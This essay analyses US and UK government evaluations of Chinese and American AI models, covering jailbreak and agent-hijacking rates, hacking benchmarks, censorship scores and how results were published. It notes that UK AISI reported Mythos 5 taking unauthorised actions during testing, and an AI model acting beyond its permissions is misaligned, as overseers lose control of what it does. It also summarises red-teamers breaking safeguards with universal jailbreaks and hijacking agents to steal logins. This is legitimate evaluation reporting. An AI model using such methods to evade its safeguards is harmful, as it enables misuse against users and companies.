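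The jailbreak comparison has the same weakness. CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models to 8%. Ticong reported ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These don't quite match NIST's numbers, perhaps because they separate different kinds of request, but they show a similarly large gap.

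The difference is very large, and no reasonable objection to the methods would eliminate it. But developers can train a model to recognise a common attack, and the American companies had probably done so. Ten months earlier, UK AISI had got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with an attack it developed itself. Newer American models may well be stronger, but CAISI's 8% figure measures only how they respond to one familiar attack.

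### Which American models were behind the averages

In its release, NIST did not name the American models it used in these safeguard tests. It compared DeepSeek with "evaluated U.S. frontier models" on hijacking and with "U.S. reference models" on jailbreaks, so the two groups may have differed. Importantly, readers can't tell from the release whether either group included gpt-oss.

If CAISI included gpt-oss in the test, and if Ticong's range refers to individual models, gpt-oss complied with no more than 12% of the malicious requests. That would show that an open-weight model can have decent safeguards, so openness wouldn't excuse DeepSeek's result. If gpt-oss was left out, CAISI compared open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones, and part of the gap may come from openness. Testers usually reach closed models through the developer's service, where extra filters can catch what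 the model itself lets through. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without such filters.

Eric Hartford makes the sharpest version of this objection in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He builds AI models with their refusals removed, and acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the matter. He called the report a "political hit piece" and complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. He is wrong to suggest that the evaluation included no open American model. It included gpt-oss, which he knew about and called "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gave no figures to support that claim.

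Earlier work by the technology company Cisco gives him some support. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that Cisco researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested R1 alongside five American models, including Llama 3.1 405B. R1 failed to block any of the attacks, and Llama did almost as badly. A single weak American model does not excuse DeepSeek, but the average for "U.S. models" would probably have looked worse if CAISI had included Llama.

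Hartford also attributed DeepSeek's weak safeguards to a smaller budget for safety training. That is plausible, but it does not excuse the weak safeguards, because a company that builds a customer service agent on R1-0528 has the same problem whatever the cause.

The numbers overstate how much the comparison matters for criminals, however. In a later report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI cautioned that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. This also applies to gpt-oss, so somebody who wants help with malware and has the hardware can get round the safeguards of either model. The 94% is therefore mainly a warning to businesses that plan to offer customers a DeepSeek model without adding their own protections.

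### Communist Party narratives

In its fifth headline, NIST said DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI used 190 politically sensitive questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. In a later, larger version of the test, CAISI described the score as the average share of the party's talking points that a model goes along with in its answer to a question.

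The absolute rates are modest. Ticong reported that V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore at least four times as high in Chinese, but only roughly twice as high in English, the language in which most of the American public would use the model.

Independent research has produced similar findings. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. The researchers asked both models each question in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and scored the 7,200 answers using AI grading and human judgment. The answers differed significantly between the two models and between the languages.

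Hartford complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. He is right about the omission, which follows from CAISI's mandate. The best defence is that Chinese and American bias have different origins. China openly regulates what its AI systems may say in order to uphold "core socialist values", so a tester has a known policy to look for. American models get their slant from their developers' choices or from their data, and there is no official list of talking points to test against. This defence of the test is fair, but it does not show that American users are better off with one slant than another.

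American models can also absorb Chinese propaganda. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. CAISI's figure of 2% to 3% for the American models is consistent with that, but NIST mentioned the American result only as the denominator of a ratio.

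### "American AI dominates"

NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in the second paragraph of the release, before giving any figures. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said. He added that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, he warned of the risks of "allowing our adversaries to control AI".

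CAISI was much more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk noted that the report describes its results as preliminary and does not endorse any model. NIST wrote in the release that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, while Lutnick said that relying on such models is dangerous. "Dominates" fairly describes GPT-5's hacking scores, but not a lead of less than one point on general knowledge, and it is false of gpt-oss, which lost to V3.1 on most of the benchmarks in the table.

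Lutnick also extended the conclusion from one company to all "foreign AI". Taken literally, his rule would mean that Britain should not rely on OpenAI. CAISI had not tested any models from France, Canada or other allies, and DeepSeek's poor result is not evidence about those models.

NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Both can be true, since downloads could have grown quickly from a small base. But Lambert and Brand pointed out that OpenAI came first in CAISI's download count because CAISI had included GPT-2, a model that predates ChatGPT by several years. Their own count, which left out such old models and filtered out suspicious spikes, looked very different. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries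 in its first four weeks. Ticong put that at about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison had received in its first month.

In June 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and after the report came out, claims spread online that DeepSeek's weights were compromised. Hartford was right to dispute these claims. NIST's release does not report any backdoor, and he found no evidence of one, or of hidden surveillance, in the full report. The login details stolen in the hijacking tests came from agents that followed a simulated attacker's instructions, which is not evidence that DeepSeek's models secretly send data to Beijing.

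Hartford went too far in accusing NIST of deliberately confusing the use of DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, with the use of downloaded weights, which does not. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its findings on hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship apply to the downloaded models that Hartford defends. His complaint applies much better to Lutnick's talk of adversaries controlling AI, because a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines depends very little on DeepSeek.

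Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders can't repeat those tests. Testers have good reason to keep questions private, because models may have seen public ones in training. Outsiders can still check some of the results, and Lambert and Brand found CAISI's numbers sound on three public benchmarks. The secrecy matters less because the main conclusions don't depend on the private tests. GPT-5's lead and the narrow gaps in knowledge both show up on public ones.

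### What came out about American models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek also included some results for American models. GPT-5 solved nearly three quarters of the Cybench challenges, and Opus 4 and GPT-5 each solved about two thirds of the tasks on CVE-Bench. In the joint reports of 2024, the institutes had treated hacking scores as a measure of possible danger. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI treated low scores as a shortcoming and high scores as proof of American leadership. NIST's release does not mention that GPT-5 was the model to worry about by the 2024 standard.

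The safeguard results for the American models are even less detailed. The release gives them only as averages over unnamed models, and only as a contrast with DeepSeek. An average of 8% could come from one model that refused everything and another that failed often, so it would not help a customer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI could have done better, without special help from developers, by publishing a short report on how each of the American models had performed. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 were commercially available, gpt-oss was free to download, and CAISI had already run its safeguard tests on American models.

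## Assessments of Chinese models from Kimi K2 to GLM-5.3

In the year after the DeepSeek report, CAISI published assessments of five more models, all from Chinese developers. Two were Kimi models from Moonshot AI, two were GLM models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and the fifth was DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI wrote these reports in a more sober tone than the first, gave the Chinese developers more credit, and focused increasingly on hacking.

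### Kimi K2 Thinking and the last censorship scores

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. It also saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, because more companies there were building models close to the best open-weight ones.

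CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in hacking and mathematics. This is odd, since Kimi's largest gains were in those two areas. It solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, although the two models tied at 40% on Cybench. It gained about seven points on each of the two mathematics tests. Its 93.1% on SMT 2025 was the highest score in the comparison, though it beat GPT-5 by the equivalent of less than one question on the 58-question test. Kimi also beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

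The censorship findings were less favourable. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions to its test since September, so these figures are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

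CAISI also reported that few people had adopted Kimi. In the month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that Chinese models were taking over the open-weight market.

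### DeepSeek V4 Pro and a single scale for all models

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five areas and combined them into one overall score for each model.

| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
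| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's published scale, the relationship is

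odds of success = 10^((θ − δ) / 400)

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has odds of 1, an even chance. Every 400 points of extra ability multiply the odds by ten. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so CAISI estimates them together, looking for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For the chart in the V4 Pro report it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave each of the five areas equal weight.

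When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds of solving it depends only on the gap between their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

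GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are fourteen times V4 Pro's, but the resulting gap in success rate depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, about 99%.

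The gap looks smaller in the benchmark averages. On the hacking test, one model scored 71% and the other 32%, so the first model's odds of success were only about five times higher. This does not necessarily contradict the overall score, because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, and both kinds reduce the difference between the averages.

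A more serious problem is that reporting a single score assumes a single kind of ability. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, yet finished 199 points below it because it did much worse on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The table has only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning, but CAISI's weighting makes those two tests two fifths of the result. CAISI also ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and used the statistical model to estimate the rest. Different but equally reasonable weights would have put V4 Pro closer to Opus 4.6, though GPT-5.5 would still have been ahead, since no model in the table beat it on any benchmark.

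### Eight months behind, but usually cheaper

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. It based this estimate on the earlier American model that performed about as well, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months before. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, so the choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by about six months.

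CAISI's procedure was better than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out errors in its own setup of the model.

Much of the disagreement comes from tests that outsiders cannot fully check, which is the assessment's weak point. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" questions come from the ARC Prize Foundation, and only a few outside parties may have seen them. DeepSeek therefore can't find out why its model failed, and readers must place a good deal of trust in an American agency that says a Chinese model does worse on the agency's own private test. The hacking result is easier to defend because CAISI built that benchmark from 285 challenges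 on an Arizona State University platform and later described it as public.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the report as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI said only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. That figure alone doesn't show whether the gap is growing, shrinking or stable.

CAISI reversed its September 2025 message on cost, finding V4 Pro "more cost efficient" than comparable American models. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

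The comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier one, though this time the result favoured DeepSeek. CAISI again used a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, which was the only one left after it removed those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved, which keeps the comparison like for like but leaves out what customers spend on failed attempts. It excluded PortBench because the comparison method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini.

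The result also depends on how a customer uses the model. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice the $0.75 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini. For input that the service had already processed and stored, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price, and its output was 23% cheaper. An agent that rereads the same long file at every step would be much cheaper to run on DeepSeek's model. A program that reads each of a million documents once and writes a one-word answer would be cheaper to run on GPT-5.4 mini.

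### GLM-5.2 and a more mixed verdict

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley praised the model, which was said to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. The article also described infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure AI risk.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, but that it did not match Opus 4.8.

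| Benchmark (score, %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

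ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, was new to the series. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choosing.

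Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In hacking, it placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months. The V4 Pro report put the lag at eight months, but that figure is not directly comparable with the six months for GLM-5.2. CAISI had since dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's worst areas, from the benchmarks it listed, which may explain part of the apparent two-month gain.

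British results support CAISI's hacking estimate. The AI Security Institute also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. It put the lag at four to seven months. That is not clearly smaller than CAISI's figure, which suggests that CAISI was not exaggerating the American lead.

The security results differed sharply from DeepSeek's in 2025. CAISI collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the most effective for each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test is more informative, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

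GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without a malicious explanation. This result matters more, because a criminal has no reason to announce bad intentions. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

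In these tests, CAISI ran Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the extra filters their developers add to the public versions. It ran GLM-5.2 without such filters, as a company hosting the model itself would. CAISI explained this clearly, and the choice is reasonable for anyone deciding what to deploy. As with DeepSeek, though, part of the American advantage may come from the filters. Scores for an American open-weight model would have helped to show whether it does, but CAISI's published scores no longer included gpt-oss, which had been in the Kimi K2 table.

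CAISI was fair to Z.ai in smaller ways too. It quoted the company's claims next to its own findings and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### A joint British and American report on Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reviving the format of their 2024 reports on American models to assess a Chinese one.

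The institutes tested only hacking. Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, so the testers presumably had to use a hosted version. They attributed the limited choice of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Because they worked quickly, they had only ExploitBench to place Kimi on the overall hacking scale, and its margin of error is wider than that of other models.

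Kimi scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% earlier in the month, and the institutes did not explain the change. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi never managed this, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it a way in and told it to do so. They added that the simulation has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains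 a route its designers deliberately included.

On average, Kimi was well behind, which matters to someone comparing national industries. But its one success in ten is alarming for a company with an old server and no security staff, because an attacker can try again. The institutes reported both results, and also said that Kimi's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of this. As in 2024, they treated hacking ability as a danger, not only as a measure of national strength.

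### GLM-5.3 and the shrinking lead

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned about its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. In the new model's card, *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" and that its results on exploitation benchmarks were more than double its predecessor's. Both models had the same base model, so all of the gain came from further training.

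eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had measured the older Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Developers and government testers use different software and limits, so Z.ai's and CAISI's results are only roughly comparable. If the comparison holds even approximately, a model that anyone can download had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in the spring.

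CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported CAISI's main finding, that no open-weight model was more capable at hacking than GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in this result. But the weakness is plausible, because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would build exploits without objection.

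Independent work also supports the ranking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implied a shorter lag, even though GLM-5.2 is the weaker model. The two groups used different benchmarks, and the closed models had kept improving, so the estimated lag can grow even after a large advance in open-weight models.

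### What CAISI stopped reporting

The later assessments have neutral titles and no quotations from politicians, unlike NIST's September 2025 release on DeepSeek. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI called the security findings "mixed" and qualified its claims about rankings with "probably". The later assessments still contain criticism, but readers can more easily see which test each criticism came from.

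CAISI also stopped publishing censorship scores after Kimi K2 Thinking. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports have no test of political slant, and the institutes assessed Kimi K3 only for hacking, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. This is surprising, because censorship was the only subject for which the White House's 2025 plan specifically mentioned publication. CAISI may have continued the tests privately. It may also have decided, after two reports with similar findings, that readers would learn little from a third. Its staff was small, and models had suddenly become able to break into networks, so prioritizing hacking was understandable.

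The change weakens a purely political explanation of the series. CAISI dropped the censorship test, which was an easy way to embarrass China because Chinese models would probably have kept scoring badly on it, and reported that V4 Pro was cheap and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack. The change does not weaken a political explanation for the choice of models, because CAISI became fairer to Chinese developers without applying the same treatment to American ones.

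### Publication after 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the press reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing. The Kimi K2 and V4 Pro evaluations were already out, and the other three followed on 17 July, 23 July and 17 September. Whatever the order covered in practice, it did not end public reports on Chinese models.

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it nine days later. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day of publication. The delay could have been due to routine checking or a review by senior officials.

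CAISI also continued to publish American models' results after June, as reference scores. The GLM-5.2 report gives exact figures for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. To measure their full ability, CAISI used versions with the developers' outer filters switched off, which it could hardly have obtained without the companies' help. CAISI therefore published the hacking scores of named American models despite the order and its need for access.

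These findings were about capabilities, however, and the American models performed better. On safeguards, CAISI named the American models it had tested, but in the text it reported their results only as a group, saying that they refused more than GLM-5.2 did. The written results in the Kimi K3 report are even vaguer, referring to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and pooling their scores. Two of these models completed the simulated attack far more often than Kimi, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven, but the institutes did not identify them in the text.

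## American models tested under agreement, with findings announced by the developers

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a closed American model before release or without its safeguards. It has had such agreements since 2024 and has often tested American models. Since January 2025, though, the public has learned mainly from the developers about the faults CAISI found in their models.

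### What the agreements cover

US AISI announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withdraw without penalty.

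On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that these built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to reflect Howard Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". All five companies therefore work with CAISI on terms that follow its 2025 mandate.

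According to the May announcement, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Neither announcement explains what CAISI must keep confidential, or whether a company may read a report before publication or block it. The 2024 terms can't have ruled out publication, because US AISI published two reports on the companies' models within four months of the announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether the renegotiated terms are stricter. NIST listed the purposes of the new agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. All of these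 benefit companies and officials, but NIST did not list informing the public as a purpose.

The White House has been no more open about its separate testing framework. Its Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### More than 40 evaluations and two named reports

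By May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this figure straight after describing what the agreements with developers allow, so it seems to refer to American models. Two of the evaluations became named reports, the joint ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Even counting the January 2025 hijacking study as a third, CAISI had published fewer than one evaluation in ten, and NIST's news list has gained no report on an American model since.

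This fraction is rough. NIST gave no breakdown, so the 40 evaluations could cover 40 models or a dozen tested several times each. CAISI could not reasonably have published results for a model the developer had not announced. If the total includes Chinese models, subtracting the five that CAISI had reported on by then would still leave more than 35.

This cannot be compared with the share of Chinese evaluations that CAISI published, because CAISI has not disclosed how many Chinese models it tested without publishing the results. The count does show that CAISI had plenty of American evaluations to choose from, so a lack of tests does not explain its silence about American models.

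### Who has to consent

The developer of a closed model decides with every release whether to allow testing, whereas the developer of an open-weight model consents once, by publishing the weights.

Citing the *Financial Times*, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

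A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions during its tests. No public evidence connects that report to the refusal. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, which might explain the refusal, but Ticong pointed out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. The institute had no means of insisting on access.

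*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on "the goodwill of a small group" of companies. The paper warns that testing on the companies' terms gradually comes to serve their purposes. The American government is in a stronger position than Britain or a private evaluator, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

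### What OpenAI and Anthropic announced in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in their products. The AI Security Institute posted a note the same day, so the parties had evidently coordinated.

The most precise account concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the agent and kept testing it after its release in July. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within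 one business day.

OpenAI added that CAISI had at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, instead attributed this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, so it is unclear which organisation initially underestimated a serious flaw. OpenAI is the more direct source, but it is an interested party, and CAISI has not given its own account.

UK AISI's work for OpenAI was longer, and the post describes it less exactly. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy documents and access to the monitoring system's reasoning. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week while OpenAI repaired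 the safeguards the institute had broken and the institute attacked them again.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change its policy enforcement or retrain its filters. OpenAI did not say it had fixed every vulnerability, and it gave no success rates or repair times for this part of the work.

OpenAI also summarised the institute's opinion for it, writing that in "UK AISI's view" the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It added that, towards the end of the testing, an attack that worked on every kind of request took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that such attacks still worked against safeguards that OpenAI was about to rely on or had already released. OpenAI says little about this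 in the post.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to detect and block jailbreaks. Government testers defeated several versions of them, before and after Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic gave five examples, some involving "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic wrote that it was still using another recent one to improve its defences.

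The post does not give the total number of flaws, success rates or repair times. It mostly credits "government red-teamers" without identifying them as British or American, so the public can't tell which institute found what.

| Tests | Flaws the company reported | Success rate | Time to repair | Figures from the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | 2 | About 50% | One business day | None |
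| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports | Not given | Not given | None |
| Both institutes on Anthropic's filters | Five examples, no total | Not given | Not given | None |

The only complete row describes the episode that ended best for the company. This may be a coincidence, since a flaw in a web product is easier to count and fix than a weakness in a filter. But OpenAI must have known how long it took to repair its biological safeguards, and Anthropic must have known how often the attacks on its filters worked.

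### What the governments added

NIST followed thirteen days later with a three-paragraph statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The agency wrote that CAISI had helped to identify "security issues" and that the companies had described "concrete security improvements", and it referred readers to the companies' websites for details. It did not give the number of flaws or name ChatGPT Agent, Claude or any other product.

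The UK AI Security Institute published a similar note, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute said the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers secure their systems. It thanked both companies for the access and, like its American counterpart, left them to announce the findings.

Five days after its statement on OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST published a release on DeepSeek that had critical headlines and gave figures for hijacked agents. The two findings differ in kind, because CAISI had measured DeepSeek's general weakness to attacks, but in ChatGPT Agent it had found two specific flaws, which OpenAI had already repaired. Still, the difference in reporting is hard to justify on grounds of secrecy. By 25 September, OpenAI had stated on its website that there had been two flaws, that the attack worked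 half the time and that the repair took a day. NIST could have repeated all of this without helping attackers, and it would have made CAISI look good.

The most likely explanation for this is an understanding, written or not, that developers announce what testers find in their own products. The American mandate alone does not explain it, because UK AISI did the same under a government that had told it to test all models, open or closed. A year earlier, in 2024, the institutes themselves published the rates at which they had got past Claude's safeguards, so the understanding either did not exist then or did not cover everything.

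### Government tests in system cards

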